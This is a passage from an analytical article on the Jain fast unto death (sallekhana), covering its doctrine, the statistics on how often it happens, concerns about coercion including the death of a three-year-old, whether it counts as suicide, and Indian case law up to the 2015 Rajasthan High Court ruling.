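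Tukol reads the same verse as part of the fast of renouncing food, and writes that a person who falls ill "is free to resume taking food". On its own, this could mean that the fast is always reversible, but the order of the verses supports the article's reading. The sick monk appears early in the poem, while he is still subduing his passions and eating little. He spreads his straw and lies down without food only several verses later, and Jacobi marks that point as the start of the fast itself.

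Another passage describes what looks like a provisional fast. A monk too ill to keep up his austerities begs for straw and withdraws with it. Jacobi translates the word for what the monk does next as a religious death, but also reports a traditional commentator's view that the monk only acts as if he were fasting to death, hoping that the illness will pass, and returns to his former life if it does. Caillat translates the same word as temporary fasts. On her reading and the commentator's, the monk has not yet bound himself for life.

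So a person may stop before taking the lifelong vow, but afterwards can stop only by breaking it. The NPR report may still be right in the sense that no one is entitled to make the person continue, since Pujyapada holds that nobody can force sallekhana on the unwilling. Jains also have confession and penance for those who fall short of their vows. But in the texts about monks whose vows are in danger, living on after breaking them is the worst outcome, and a layperson under the final vow has taken a monk's vows too. A person who changed his mind would go against both this teaching and his own vows, perhaps in front of the people who had come to honour him.

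Someone who recovers after taking the final vow faces an especially difficult conflict, because Asadhara forbids injuring a body that can still serve the religious life, yet the vow remains in force. The advice to wait makes this conflict rarer but doesn't resolve it. But the longer a person puts off the final vow, the weaker he is likely to be when the teacher has to judge whether he really wants it.

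## How many people take the vow, and do they choose it freely?

India has no official count of deaths by sallekhana. The numbers, and most of the evidence on whether people chose the fast freely, come from families, disciples and Jain journals that wanted the deaths remembered.

### Memorial stones and a modern revival

The earliest of these records are memorial stones, which Jains in southern India call *nishidhi*. They list names, dates and the austerities each person performed. Shravanabelgola, a Jain pilgrimage town in Karnataka, has 93 of them, dating from about the sixth century to the nineteenth, and 54 of those are from about the eighth century or earlier.

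Some of those who died under the vow were kings. One pillar at Shravanabelgola commemorates Marasimha, who ruled the Western Ganga kingdom, and another commemorates Indraraja, the grandson of a Rashtrakuta king, who died under the vow in 982. At Doddahundi, also in Karnataka, the son of the ninth-century Ganga king Nitimarga put up a stone with a carving of his father's death. An heir had obvious reasons to show his father dying a holy death, so the stone is better evidence that such a death brought honour than of how the king came to choose it.

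The stones for women need the same caution. Parasher-Sen (2011), in *Bearing History*, compares Jain texts that forbade women to seek liberation through the fast with inscriptions from the Deccan plateau, which show that women undertook it anyway. The *Bhagavati-Aradhana* was less strict and allowed women to take the vow. The women left no account of their own, and Parasher-Sen points out that the people who had cared for the dying commissioned the inscriptions.

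By about the twelfth century, sallekhana seems to have stopped being even an ideal for laypeople, according to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive. Later memorial stones show that some Jains still took the vow, but it became rare. Jain literature records at least 37 cases between 1800 and 1992, or about one every five years. The death of the Digambara teacher Shantisagara in 1955 revived the practice among the monks of his branch.

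### From 350 notices to 240 deaths a year

The most widely quoted modern figure, 240 deaths a year, comes from D. S. Baya, who collected reports of the vow for his doctoral thesis and later published them as a book. He summarises the work in a paper in the International School for Jain Studies' *Study Notes* (2012). He found 350 cases in Jain weeklies and monthlies and the Udaipur editions of two Hindi dailies for the ten years from January 1994 to December 2003 (other writers often give 1993 to 2003). Of these, 260 were Svetambara and 90 Digambara.

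Baya could consult only about 750 of the 1,500 issues published in those years, so he doubled 350 to 700. This is reasonable if the missing issues were like the ones he read. He then more than tripled the total, to 2,400, because his periodicals served only some sections of the Jain community, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. As a check, he cites a 2001 report in *India Today* that two Svetambara sects alone claimed 170 cases a year. That makes 240 a year for all Jains believable, though the claim came from communities that take pride in these deaths.

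Other estimates range from five to 550 cases a year. Jitendra Shah, director of an institute of Indology in Ahmedabad, also gives an average of about 240, but he was probably repeating Baya, since the figures match so exactly. The NPR report on WFAE gives about 200 without a source. Knowt's *Ritual Death in a Secular State*, study notes on an academic article of that name, lists figures from two other writers. Bilimoria estimated five to ten cases a year in 1992 but acknowledged that many might go unreported. Babulal Jain Ujjwal counted 465 in 2008 and 550 in 2009. Mikaela Chase, the anthropologist whose fieldwork Jain Avenue describes, thinks the true number is closer to Ujjwal's than to Baya's.

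The 2011 census counted 4.45 million Jains, so 240 sallekhana deaths a year would mean that about one Jain in 18,500 dies this way annually, and 550 would mean about one in 8,000. If Jains die at roughly the Indian rate at the time of that census, about seven per thousand each year, some 31,000 die annually, and sallekhana accounts for between 0.8% and 1.8% of those deaths. It is therefore rare even among Jains, but an ordinary Jain may well know a family in which it has happened.

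Cases go unrecorded mainly because these counts include only deaths that someone announced, so they miss families that keep the matter private or have no link with a Jain journal. Jains also disagree about which deaths count as sallekhana. Chase reports that some orthodox Jains do not accept a layperson's vow as sallekhana at all, and that others quietly doubt whether a particular publicised death met the religious requirements.

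Baya may also have counted some people who never took the vow. Most notices said only that a person had died a "peaceful death" (*samadhimarana*), and he assumed that everyone described this way had taken the vow on the day they died. He found evidence of a preparatory penance in only 26 of the 350 cases. If his assumption is right, most of these people took the vow when they were already dying, and the long, deliberate fast that the scriptures describe happens far fewer than 240 times a year.

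### Who takes the vow

Baya's breakdown shows that the two branches differ sharply.

| Branch | Monks | Nuns | Laymen | Laywomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digambara | 41 | 35 | 9 | 4 |
| Svetambara | 11 | 26 | 97 | 119 |

These rows add up to 342, eight short of his total, and his paper has other errors. It gives lay men as 1.0% and lay women as 0.6% of the Digambara cases, but nine men and four women out of 89 are about 10% and 4.5%. Knowt repeats the wrong percentages. The general pattern is still clear, with monks and nuns making up 85% of the Digambara cases and laypeople 85% of the Svetambara ones.

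Part of this difference may come from how people are classified. According to Chase, Digambara householders who take the vow must also accept initiation and leave home, while Svetambaras may remain at home as laypeople. Some of Baya's Digambara monks and nuns may therefore have been householders until shortly before they died. The difference also explains why accounts of who takes the vow disagree. NPR's reporter, who interviewed a Jain holy man, wrote that many of those who fast to death are monks, but only 54 of the 350 people in Baya's sample were monks.

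The sources also conflict on whether more women than men take the vow. By Baya's own totals, 188 of the 350 were women, or 54%. Men were the majority among Digambaras (56%) and women among Svetambaras (57%). Chase found a much higher proportion of women. In 23 of the 30 families she spoke to in Mumbai in early 2020, the person fasting was a woman.

We can learn little about Jains in general from her figure, because she set out to study elderly laywomen and worked in one city. Baya's larger, more varied sample is a better guide, but it comes from published notices, and editors may have found some deaths more newsworthy than others. A small female majority needs no special explanation, because women tend to live longer than men, so more of them reach the ages at which people take the vow, and Jain nuns outnumber monks.

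The average age of the people in the sample was 77, and the largest group were in their eighties. However, 81 notices gave no age, and Baya distributed those cases across the age groups in proportion to the rest. Only ten people were 50 or younger. He attributes 337 of the deaths to old age or incurable disease and the other 13 to accidents or emergencies. He puts old age and incurable disease in one category, so it is impossible to tell how many people took the vow because they were old but not otherwise dying.

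### Are widows and elderly relatives pressed into it?

The petition that led the Rajasthan High Court to ban the practice in 2015 alleged that families use it to coerce widows and elderly relatives into dying. Knowt also mentions gossip that the vow is a way to get rid of women who are no longer useful, or to keep them from their property.

If this were the main purpose of the practice, most of the dead would be laywomen and few would be men. But men make up 46% of Baya's sample, laywomen 36%, and nuns, who had given up property and family long before, 18%. These figures are strong evidence against the charge as a description of sallekhana in general. They do not rule out pressure in particular families, since Baya did not record which women were widows, who stood to inherit, or who first proposed the vow.

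Press reports of individual deaths give some grounds for concern. NDTV's *Santhara Debate Gathers Steam* (2006) reported that Kela Devi, a 93-year-old woman in Jaipur, had been perfectly healthy when she began the fast. If so, she met Samantabhadra's conditions only on the loosest reading, which accepts old age alone. Her relatives said they were both sad and happy about the death she had chosen. A family would say that whether or not they had encouraged her, so it doesn't help settle whether she chose freely.

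Some reports do not make clear who decided. Chase (2020) discusses a woman whose family had her discharged from hospital while she still had a severe lung infection. She stopped treatment, took the vow and died the next day. It is unclear from the doctor's account, on which the newspapers relied, whether she had asked her family to arrange the discharge.

Chase's longest case history suggests the opposite. Nirmala Shah, a Svetambara woman in Mumbai, wanted no more hospital treatment when her cancer returned in 2019, but her children persuaded her to have chemotherapy. The side effects were severe, and the cancer came back within a month of the last session. She begged her children to let her stop treatment, and they agreed. She gradually stopped eating, and her son Sanjay later concluded that she had already begun the fast in her own mind. When the family's guru visited, she told him that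 she wanted to take the vow but couldn't, because she relied on certain comforts in the heat. He offered to let her keep them, but she took the vow without them. The whole family gave their permission.

In this case the children pressed their parent to go on living, and Chase found that other families had also urged the dying person to wait. The family's permission matters more in these cases than in the older texts, where the dying person asks relatives for forgiveness. Relatives who can refuse permission can protect someone from a rash decision, but they can also convey their own wishes by agreeing too readily.

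However, people can be influenced without being coerced. Sanjay told Chase that his mother had felt guilty all her life because she became ill whenever she tried to fast, even for a day. She already felt that she had failed at a duty, so nobody had to urge her to take the vow. Chase sees a "shadow of gender" in this guilt, and in the way Shah first gave in to her children's wishes and only slowly resisted them.

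Other relatives had their own theories about why women take the vow more often. Some said that women are at home more and are more devout, and others that they are used to work and sacrifice. A few said that women kill more small creatures when they clean the house and so have more to atone for. That belief would give a woman a reason to fast that her husband doesn't have. But Chase does not report that any of the women who took the vow gave these reasons herself.

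Sanjay's account also shows that a dying person's calm proves little. He admired his mother for never complaining, but he insisted that she must have been in pain and could not understand where it had gone. On her last morning, the family saw her grimace and lose the calm she had shown throughout the fast.

Neither Baya nor Chase reports a proven case of an adult forced into the vow, but neither was well placed to find one. Baya read announcements by people who approved of the deaths. Chase could seldom talk to the people fasting and learned most of what she knows from relatives. A relative who had pressured a parent would be unlikely to tell her.

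### The comparison with sati

Sati was the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. According to Knowt, the petition against sallekhana borrowed its language from the laws India passed after a young widow, Roop Kanwar, burned to death in Rajasthan in 1987. Those laws punish people who glorify sati as well as those who take part in it.

The comparison with sati is a poor one in most respects. Sati was only for women, and it was prompted by the husband's death, however young and healthy the widow was. Men take the vow of sallekhana almost as often as women do, and the condition for taking it is that one's own body is failing. Some medieval inscriptions commemorate husbands and wives together, but in those cases both had taken the vow. Jain defenders of the practice have insisted that it differs from sati. Chase agrees that the history of sati cannot simply be applied to sallekhana,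 but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss gender.

The comparison with sati is strongest on glorification. A law against glorifying sati makes sense only if honouring one woman's death puts pressure on other women, and Jains honour sallekhana openly. Crowds came to Shrutasagara's fast for his blessing and for the merit of seeing him. Anmol Mati's funeral procession passed through the main streets of Khategaon, and Amar Ujala reports that many non-Jain townspeople joined it.

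Honour of this kind could affect a choice without anyone intending it. An old woman who fears she is a burden to her children may see that the vow would make her last illness a source of pride for them. Her children share the honour, so they have a motive to welcome the idea, though they might not notice that motive in themselves. Sanjay Shah said he felt lucky and that his mother's death had brought him closer to his religion. Chase also finds signs that more laypeople have taken the vow since 2006, as news coverage and social media spread admiration for it.

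A Jain could answer that admiration encourages people to do many good and difficult things, and that we don't usually call those choices unfree. That is true, but someone who gives to charity because others admire it can stop giving next year. A public fast also has more witnesses than a private one, which should make crude coercion harder, but the crowds arrive after the person has taken the vow, so they don't see the decision being made.

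Some Jains would prefer that the fast receive less acclaim, or none. Pratik Jain, a 40-year-old accountant, told NPR that the fast was an extreme that had held the religion back, and that he wanted Jains to end it.

### The death of Viyana Jain

Viyana Jain was three years old and the only child of Piyush and Varsha Jain, who both worked in IT in Indore, Madhya Pradesh. Doctors found a brain tumour in December 2024, according to NDTV's *Terminally Ill 3-Year-Old 'Fasts To Death' In Jain Ritual, Experts Raise Concerns* (2025), or in January, according to The Hans India's *Three-Year-Old Dies After Parents Initiate Jain Fasting Ritual Following Brain Tumor Diagnosis*. She improved at first after surgery, but in March 2025 her condition worsened and she had difficulty eating and drinking.

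On 21 March Viyana's parents took her to a Jain monk, Rajesh Muni Maharaj. Her father told NDTV they had not gone there intending her to take the vow. The monk told them her condition was serious and suggested the vow, and everyone in the family agreed. Her mother said he had "inspired" them and explained everything. He performed the rites with the parents' consent, and Viyana died about ten minutes later.

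Headlines reported that she had fasted to death, but a fast can't kill anyone in ten minutes, and it was her illness that had stopped her from eating properly. The vow her family gave her was closer to a last rite for a dying child. Baya's figures suggest that many adults also take the vow in their last hours, but an adult has usually at least had the chance to ask for it beforehand.

Rajesh Muni answered the question of consent by claiming that Viyana had the religious understanding of a 50-year-old. Jains believe that a young child's soul can have had countless past lives, so this may sound less strange to them than to outsiders. But Jain teachings require much more of the dying person, including confessing past wrongs and giving up attachment to life. A three-year-old can't do these things, or give the willing consent that Pujyapada required.

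NDTV reported that more than 100 people had taken the vow under the monk's guidance. Amar Ujala's *Panipat News* (2026) describes a Dr Rajesh Muni, apparently the same man, who wrote a doctoral thesis on about a thousand cases and has given the vow to 136 people. The parents therefore had good reason to regard him as an expert, and they consulted him when they were least able to question him.

Critics also objected to her care. A writer on the Indian blog Kafila argued that she should have been in hospital, receiving palliative care, and that her parents had moved her to the monk's ashram although she must have been in great pain. The writer also said the monk had persuaded them that the vow would lessen her suffering and improve her next birth. For parents who believed this, agreeing was an act of love. The objection is that nobody present was judging her interests independently of that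 belief.

The parents then obtained a certificate naming Viyana as the youngest person in the world to take the vow. It came from the Golden Book of World Records, which *3-yr-old dies as parents make her take 'Santhara' vow in MP* (Tomar, 2025) describes as US-based. The certificate honours a decision that other people made for her, and a record for the youngest also invites other families to consider the vow for a small child.

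DW's *Police probe parents of teen who died* (2016) reported that Aradhana Samdariya, a 13-year-old Jain girl in Hyderabad, had died shortly after ending a long religious fast. Her fast was not sallekhana, because she was not dying when she began it and was meant to survive it. Police opened a case of culpable homicide. She may have wanted to fast, but activists and police held that children should not undertake such fasts at all.

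Viyana's death drew a slower response, because the police in Indore had not heard of it. It became news only about six weeks later, when her parents received the certificate. The state's child rights commission then decided to send the district magistrate a notice. Omkar Singh, a member of the commission, told the news agency PTI that it particularly wanted to know how a three-year-old could have consented, according to the Free Press Journal's *Indore* (2025). In July, after a local activist petitioned the Madhya Pradesh High Court, the judges asked the parents and the government to respond, according to The Week's *Death of 3-year-old girl due to 'Santhara'* (2025).

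## Is sallekhana suicide?

The answer depends partly on what "suicide" means. Critics and defenders of the vow rely on three definitions: a death that someone causes knowingly and voluntarily, one that someone causes out of passion or despair, and one that someone intends as well as foresees. The legal question is separate. According to Mondaq's *Santhara Conflicts Between Religious Choice Of A Jain And Prescription Of Law*, the judges who banned the practice in 2015 wrote that showing it was not suicide would not by itself make it a protected religious practice.

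We can test all three definitions on Shantisagara, the Digambara teacher whom Tukol presents at the end of his book as the best illustration that the vow is not suicide. Shantisagara became a naked monk in 1922, when he was nearly 50. In July 1955 he told his followers that his eyesight was failing. It had improved a little when he stayed at the same holy place two years earlier, but this time it had not. He now depended on others even to walk, and so he was breaking his vows more every day. Two doctors found that he was developing a cataract, which might take seven or eight years before it could be operated on. He concluded that he would not get his sight back. He took a temporary vow, continued into a fast until death, and died that September in his early eighties.

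### A death that someone knowingly causes

Markandey Katju, a retired judge of India's Supreme Court, takes the broadest view of suicide. "Ultimately suicide means putting an end to your life," he told NPR in a report on WFAE. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, whose view Tukol discusses, likewise thought the deciding factor was whether the person knew the act would be fatal.

By this definition Shantisagara's death was suicide. He knew that the fast would kill him, nobody forced him into it, and without it he might have lived for years. A defender could object that he only stopped eating, which is different from killing. But a parent who stops feeding a baby causes the baby's death, so not doing something can cause death.

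Katju's definition includes too many other deaths. Tukol quotes the French psychiatrist Esquirol, who denied that a man kills himself when he goes to certain death for his country's safety or "to keep pledged faith". A patient who asks doctors to switch off a ventilator also knows that death will follow. As a judge in 2011, Katju himself accepted the withdrawal of life support in limited circumstances.

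Someone who holds Katju's view can answer that the enemy kills the soldier and the disease kills the patient, whereas the fast itself killed Shantisagara. That distinction is fair, but it moves the argument from what a person knows to what causes the death. They can also accept the long list and treat "suicide" as a neutral description that covers admirable deaths as well as desperate ones, as some scholars of Jainism do. Jacobi calls the fast suicide throughout his notes to the *Acaranga Sutra*, and Caillat also uses the word in *Fasting Unto Death According To Jaina Tradition*, but neither condemns the practice.

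Most Jains would still refuse to call sallekhana suicide, because the word is rarely neutral in ordinary speech. The holy man Dharamchand Shastri told NPR that he would certainly take the vow one day, and added, "I will not be committing suicide." If Katju's definition is neutral, he and Shastri may agree on all the facts and disagree only about whether to call it suicide.

### A death that comes from passion

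Pujyapada argued that sallekhana is not suicide because it does not come from passion, which he considered necessary for any act to count as injury. On his view, a person commits suicide only if passion drives them to end their own life. Amritchandra and Asadhara made the same argument.

Tukol, who had judged criminal cases, also compares the intentions, circumstances, means and consequences of sallekhana and suicide. He says a person who takes the vow wants release from karma, meets the conditions in scripture, uses no sudden or violent method, and leaves behind relatives who celebrate the death. He quotes an encyclopaedia's list of traits typical of suicidal people, including hopelessness, exhaustion, anger, guilt and an inability to see alternatives, and finds none of them in people who take the vow.

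Parts of this comparison are weak. The method can't be decisive, because Jain teachers condoned the quick deaths of the monks in the *Bhagavati-Aradhana* stories. Relatives may celebrate and grieve at once, as Kela Devi's family did. The encyclopaedia describes typical suicides, so a death without these traits could still be an untypical one. One trait even comes close to fitting Shantisagara, who, Tukol writes, felt that only one course was open to him, although his doctors had mentioned an operation. He did have a reason to rule out the operation, since he was over 80 and would have gone on breaking his vows in the meantime.

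The argument therefore depends on whether the person acts from passion, and Shantisagara seems not to have. According to Tukol, he asked everyone's forgiveness, preached a sermon during the fast, and stayed peaceful to the end. But Tukol revered him, and most of the people around him were devotees.

Calm people can also choose to die for worldly reasons. Tukol mentions the Stoics, ancient philosophers who left each person to decide whether life or death was preferable. A Stoic might decide, after years of thought and without anger or despair, that he has lived long enough and would like to spare his heirs some expense. His death doesn't seem to count as suicide under Pujyapada's condition, but most people would call it suicide.

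A Jain can reply that this man is not free of passion. In Jain ethics, passion includes any attachment to worldly things, however quietly felt, and concern for an inheritance is such an attachment. This reply excludes the Stoic, but it also changes the test, which now depends on the person's aim. A reviewer in *Jain Journal 1977 10* (1977) summed up Tukol's view this way, as the claim that sallekhana is not suicide "when it serves a spiritual end".

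Other people have died for spiritual ends, though, such as a widow who went calmly to her husband's pyre, believing that she would join him in heaven. To exclude her, a Jain has to say that her belief was false and that she acted from delusion, which Pujyapada lists with attachment and aversion. An outsider can't apply the test in this form without first deciding which religion is right.

The *Kundalakesi*, a Buddhist epic in Tamil, likened the fast to suicide. According to *Jaina Literature in Tamil*, an unknown Jain poet modelled the *Neelakesi* on it to refute its philosophy. Chakravarti and Ramesh tentatively date him to between the fourth and fifth centuries. Only fragments of the *Kundalakesi* survive, so the Buddhist side of the dispute is hard to reconstruct. According to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, Buddhists generally accepted a chosen death only in exceptional cases,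 usually to relieve someone else's suffering, and otherwise held that a person should wait and bear his own. A Buddhist who held this view would not excuse a monk's fast merely because he was calm.

The quarrel also counts against Tukol's claim that nobody in India ever equated the fast with suicide. He says the confusion arose because Europeans had a single word for every self-chosen death and wrote India's laws in English. But the *Neelakesi* answered an Indian critic, and so did Pujyapada in the sixth century.

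If despair is what makes a death suicide, psychiatrists should have something to contribute. *Jainism* (Somasundaram, Tejus Murthy and Raghavan, 2016), a paper in the Indian Journal of Psychiatry, discusses the controversy and gives the deaths of the teacher Bhadrabahu and the emperor Chandragupta Maurya as examples. According to Jain tradition, Bhadrabahu led his disciples south to escape a long famine and took the vow when he felt that his end was near. These examples are good evidence of how much Jains have honoured the vow, but no one can assess the state of mind of men who died more than two thousand years ago. Assessing a living person would also be difficult, because someone preparing for the vow deliberately loses interest in food, business and company, and a depressed person may lose interest in the same things.

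### A death that someone foresees but does not intend

Katju also told NPR, "You're aiming at death." A defender of the vow can deny this and still accept that the person knows he will die. People often foresee results they do not intend, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to stop an infection, knowing that the patient will limp. On this view, a death is suicide only if the person wants it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

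In *Decoding The Judgement on Sallekhana Santhara of The Rajasthan High Court*, C. Devkumar Jain gives an example that fits this idea. A devout passenger on a plane that is about to explode takes the vow, knowing that he can't survive. He accepts his death without having sought it. But the explosion kills him, and the vow doesn't affect when he dies. The example therefore fits people who take the vow in their last hours, as many in Baya's sample probably did, but it fits Shantisagara poorly.

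We have to ask whether dying was Shantisagara's way of getting what he wanted. He wanted to stop breaking his vows and to wear away karma. In Jain doctrine the austerity wears away karma, not the death, so the fast would have done this even if he had survived. He would also have stopped breaking his vows as soon as he stopped walking about. On this reading, his death was a result of his plan and not a means it required.

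Shantisagara's remarks about his eyes support this reading. A person who does not want to die should be glad to recover, like the merchant whose fire goes out. Shantisagara had noticed when his sight improved, was sorry that it had not improved again, and decided to fast only after the doctors had seen him. A man who wanted to die would have had little reason to mention the earlier improvement. If his eyes had cleared in July, he would probably have gone on walking and preaching.

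A person can be content to die without being disappointed to survive. The traditional commentator who tells sick monks to return to their former life if they recover adds that if they die, "it is all for the best". Similarly, a woman may feel relieved when her father dies after a long illness, even though she would have been delighted if he had recovered.

The lifelong vow makes this defence harder to sustain, because it binds even someone who recovers. If Shantisagara's sight had returned in September, he would have had to keep fasting even though his reason for starting was gone. A critic can fairly say that a person who promises to go without food until he dies has made death part of the plan.

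A Jain can answer that such a person would be keeping a promise, like Esquirol's hero, and would still not want to die. The answer is convincing if he made the promise when recovery already seemed impossible, since he then had no reason to expect that keeping it would ever mean giving up a chance to live. This is one reason the advice to delay the final vow matters. The answer is less convincing for Ananda, who needed to recover only from his own austerities.

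Of the three definitions, this one fits ordinary judgements best, because it excludes the soldier and includes the calm Stoic without depending on what either believes about the soul. It also gives different results for different people who take the vow. A vow in the last hours of an illness is not suicide. Shantisagara's decision in July probably wasn't either, though the vow that followed makes his case less clear. By this definition, Ananda's death is hard to distinguish from suicide, even though Jains regard it as a model. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Santhara* makes the general complaint that critics ignore the intent behind the vow. Defenders who argue this way are right that intent matters, but they assume that everyone who takes the vow has the same intent.

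### Whether it is right to leave

Some critics think the fast is wrong whether or not it counts as suicide. Mrs Sinclair Stevenson, who wrote *The Heart of Jainism*, compared the fasting monk to a soldier deserting his post, since he seeks to free his own soul while the sorrows of the world still need relief. Tukol calls this uncharitable and replies that an ascetic takes the vow only after a life of preaching, when he is convinced that his end is near.

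Shantisagara had certainly served, having preached for more than thirty years. In 1944, when white ants were eating the palm-leaf manuscripts of some major Digambara scriptures, he suggested that his followers copy the texts onto copper plates. It is less certain that his end was near, since he brought it about himself. When his devotees pressed him to stay with them that summer, he asked them to let him live in his own way.

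Shekhar Hattangadi, who made a documentary about the practice, told NPR that Jains, unlike Christians, Jews and Muslims, do not believe that God has a claim on a person's life. This difference explains part of the disagreement. Tukol traces the disapproval back to Pythagoras and Plato, who thought that people should wait until God released them. But Stevenson's complaint also concerns the people the monk leaves behind, an objection that would hold even if there were no God. A version of this objection also appears in the Jain story of the teacher who refused to let Samantabhadra fast to death because Samantabhadra still had important work to do.

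### A dying patient who refuses food

The nearest parallel to sallekhana in modern medicine is a terminally ill patient's choice to stop eating and drinking. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, the online companion to a book by the American philosopher Margaret Battin, notes the resemblance. Its introduction describes death in sallekhana as the expected and accepted result of the fast.

Purushottama Bilimoria, cited in Indica Today, reports that Jain ethical texts define sallekhana as abstaining from food "until death arrives". Under this definition the fast ends at death, but death may or may not be its aim. The article also cites Whitney Braun for the idea that the vow combines a duty to oneself with a duty to the environment, whereas a patient who refuses food in hospital is unlikely to have the second duty in mind. Sean Hillman's chapter in a D.K. Printworld collection discusses the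 fast alongside a Buddhist end-of-life practice, and the editors placed it in the medical part of the book.

Nagin J. Shah's foreword to Tukol's book cites an account that the Bombay solicitor Chimanlal Chakubhai Shah published in 1976 of his mother's death. She had jaundice, her doctors suspected liver cancer, and treatment was not helping. She refused hospital admission and intravenous feeding, and asked her relatives to let her die peacefully. Then she took the vow from a Jain monk and listened to religious songs until she died. Many dying patients with no religion have made the same choices, without the monk or the vow.

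A Jain who takes the vow of sallekhana accepts requirements that a hospital patient who refuses food does not. The patient may refuse because she is tired of pain and wants it to end, and doctors would find that understandable, but in a Jain it would be a fault because longing for death is one of the vow's five transgressions. Many patients would be glad to be asleep at the end, while a Jain hopes to die fully conscious and in meditation. A patient who changes her mind can also ask for a meal without breaking a vow.

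The two also differ over who may begin. Mrs Shah was probably close to death whatever she did, so her fast could at most hasten it. Shantisagara's doctors had described an eye condition. No hospital would accept a cataract as a reason for a patient to stop eating, but he thought it reason enough that he could no longer walk without breaking his vows.

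## What have Indian courts and lawmakers decided?

Only one Indian court has given a full ruling on sallekhana, and that ruling is on hold. In August 2015 the Rajasthan High Court declared the fast suicide and ordered the state to stop it. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended the order so that it could hear an appeal, which was still pending in June 2026. Parliament has since rewritten much of the criminal law that the High Court applied.

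### Rights, offences and the essential practice test

Article 21 of the Indian constitution forbids the state to take anyone's life or liberty except by a procedure set by law, and judges have interpreted it as a right to live with dignity. Article 25 gives everyone freedom of conscience and the right to profess, practise and propagate a religion. That freedom is subject to public order, morality and health, and to the other fundamental rights, including Article 21. Jains also rely on Article 26, which allows a religious denomination to manage its own religious affairs, and on Article 29, which allows a group with its own culture to conserve it.

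The criminal law in 2015 was still the Indian Penal Code of 1860. Attempted suicide carried up to a year in prison, a fine, or both under section 309, and abetting a suicide carried up to ten years in prison and a fine under section 306. No court can punish someone who has died, so section 309 could only apply to a person who was still fasting or had stopped. The monk who gave the vow and the relatives at the bedside risked the much longer sentence under section 306.

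Indian courts decide which customs Article 25 protects by asking whether a practice is essential to the religion. *Sabarimala Reference* (Bakshi, 2026), a report for the legal news site LiveLaw, traces this test to two Supreme Court cases. In 1954 the court distinguished a community's religious practices from its secular affairs. In 1961 it remarked that the constitution protects only practices that are "essential and integral" to a religion. The court didn't need this remark to decide the case, but later judges adopted it as a rule.

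The test requires judges to work out what a religion demands of its followers. The Rajasthan High Court's judgment in *Nikhil Soni Vs Union of India and Others* (2015) cites two examples. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the head of the Dawoodi Bohras, a Muslim community, could excommunicate members on religious grounds, because doing so kept the religion strong. In a later case about cattle in Gujarat, it held that Muslims had no protected right to slaughter cows at the festival of Bakr-Id, because the festival did not require it and Article 25 does not cover optional practices. The second ruling could make sallekhana harder to defend, since nobody may be made to take the vow.

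### A right to live and a right to die

In *P. Rathinam* (1994), two Supreme Court judges struck down section 309. They reasoned that a right usually includes the freedom not to use it. Because freedom of speech allows people to stay silent, they argued, a right to live should allow people not to live.

Gian Kaur and her husband, convicted by a court in Punjab of abetting a suicide, relied on that ruling to argue that if people had a right to die, helping someone to die could not be a crime. Five judges heard their case in 1996 and overruled *Rathinam*. They rejected the comparison with speech because a person who stays silent merely refrains from doing something, while suicide requires "certain positive overt acts". They also reasoned that Article 21 protects life and so cannot include a right to end it.

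But the judges in *Gian Kaur* distinguished a right to die from dignity in dying. They thought the right to live with dignity, which lasts until natural death, might include a dying person's right to die with dignity "when his life is ebbing out". They reasoned that when someone is terminally ill or in a permanent vegetative state, and death is certain and imminent, ending life early only speeds up a process that has already begun. They wrote that such cases "may" fall within Article 21, but did not decide whether the law should allow ending life early.

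Both sides in the sallekhana dispute have quoted *Gian Kaur* ever since. Opponents cite the holding that nobody has a right to end their own life. Defenders cite the passage about a dying person, which fits anyone who takes the vow in the last hours of an illness but not Shantisagara, whose natural death had not begun when his sight failed. The phrase about overt acts might help his case a little, because giving up food looks more like staying silent than like taking poison, though the judges were not thinking of fasting when they wrote it.

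In 2006 Nikhil Soni, a lawyer in Jaipur, challenged sallekhana itself through a public interest petition, which lets a person in India sue over a matter that does not affect them personally. He asked the High Court to declare the practice illegal, have recent cases investigated, and treat people who helped as criminals. A later affidavit described the death of Vimla Jain, whose family had announced her fast in newspaper obituaries with a photograph of her decorated body. So many people asked to join the case that the court at first admitted only organisations. The case waited for a hearing from August 2008 until April 2015.

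In 2011, while Soni's petition was pending, the Supreme Court decided the case of Aruna Shanbaug, a nurse who had been in a vegetative state since a man attacked her in 1973. Markandey Katju, whose broad definition of suicide came up earlier, was one of the judges. They ruled that doctors could withdraw life support from a patient who could not consent if a High Court approved after hearing from the family and a committee of three doctors. They also said that a conscious patient who refuses life-saving treatment commits no crime. They wrote that they did not need to decide whether a person who refuses food in order to die commits an offence under section 309.

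### What each side told the High Court

Soni argued that a fast until death is an intentional killing of oneself, which the Penal Code made a crime, and that the right to life overrides religious freedom. He called the practice abhorrent to modern thinking. He also alleged that it had become a way to gain social status, and that relatives sometimes tied a fasting person to a chair or bed and refused them food when they wanted to stop. The judges recorded this allegation but made no finding on it and mentioned no supporting evidence.

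The state of Rajasthan, which Soni had sued, took the Jains' side. Its lawyers argued that nobody had complained to the police about any of the deaths, that Soni had done no research, and that the vow was a religious practice. They relied on Tukol's book. The judges described the state's position as a "curious plea" that arose from confusion and a protectionist attitude.

A Jain association in Jaipur, the Sthanakvasi Jain Shravak Sangh, filed the fullest reply. (The Sthanakvasis are a Svetambara sect.) It compared the fast to moving from a rented house, the body, into one's own. It listed the features of suicide much as Tukol had, and quoted the passage in *Gian Kaur* about dying with dignity. It also cited American and British cases in which judges had allowed doctors to withdraw life support, and argued that Indian law does not allow anyone to force another person to eat.

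Some of the association's arguments damaged its own case. To distinguish the vow from suicide, it needed to show that a Jain under the vow does not seek death. Yet it also argued that "a man has moral right to terminate his life", and that Hindu gods and saints had ended theirs. It told the court that the fast leaves "ample time for further reconsideration", although Jain tradition does not allow anyone to take back the final vow. It also claimed that no law could punish an act that a religion approves, a principle that would have protected sati too.

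The association's most damaging statements concerned the vow's purpose. It denied that Jains take the vow to obtain moksha, and explained that the vow shortens the series of births that lead there. It added that few people could undertake the vow, because it requires an unshakeable conviction that soul and body are separate. This is an accurate account of Jain doctrine. But the judges were about to ask whether the vow was essential to the religion, and a Jain body had now told them that most Jains could not take it and that it did not lead directly to the religion's highest goal.

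### The judgment of 10 August 2015

Chief Justice Sunil Ambwani wrote the judgment for himself and Justice Veerender Singh Siradhana. Most of it reproduces the pleadings and earlier rulings, and the court's own reasoning takes up only four paragraphs near the end. The judges framed the dispute as one "short question", whether the fast is an essential tenet of Jainism that Article 25 protects.

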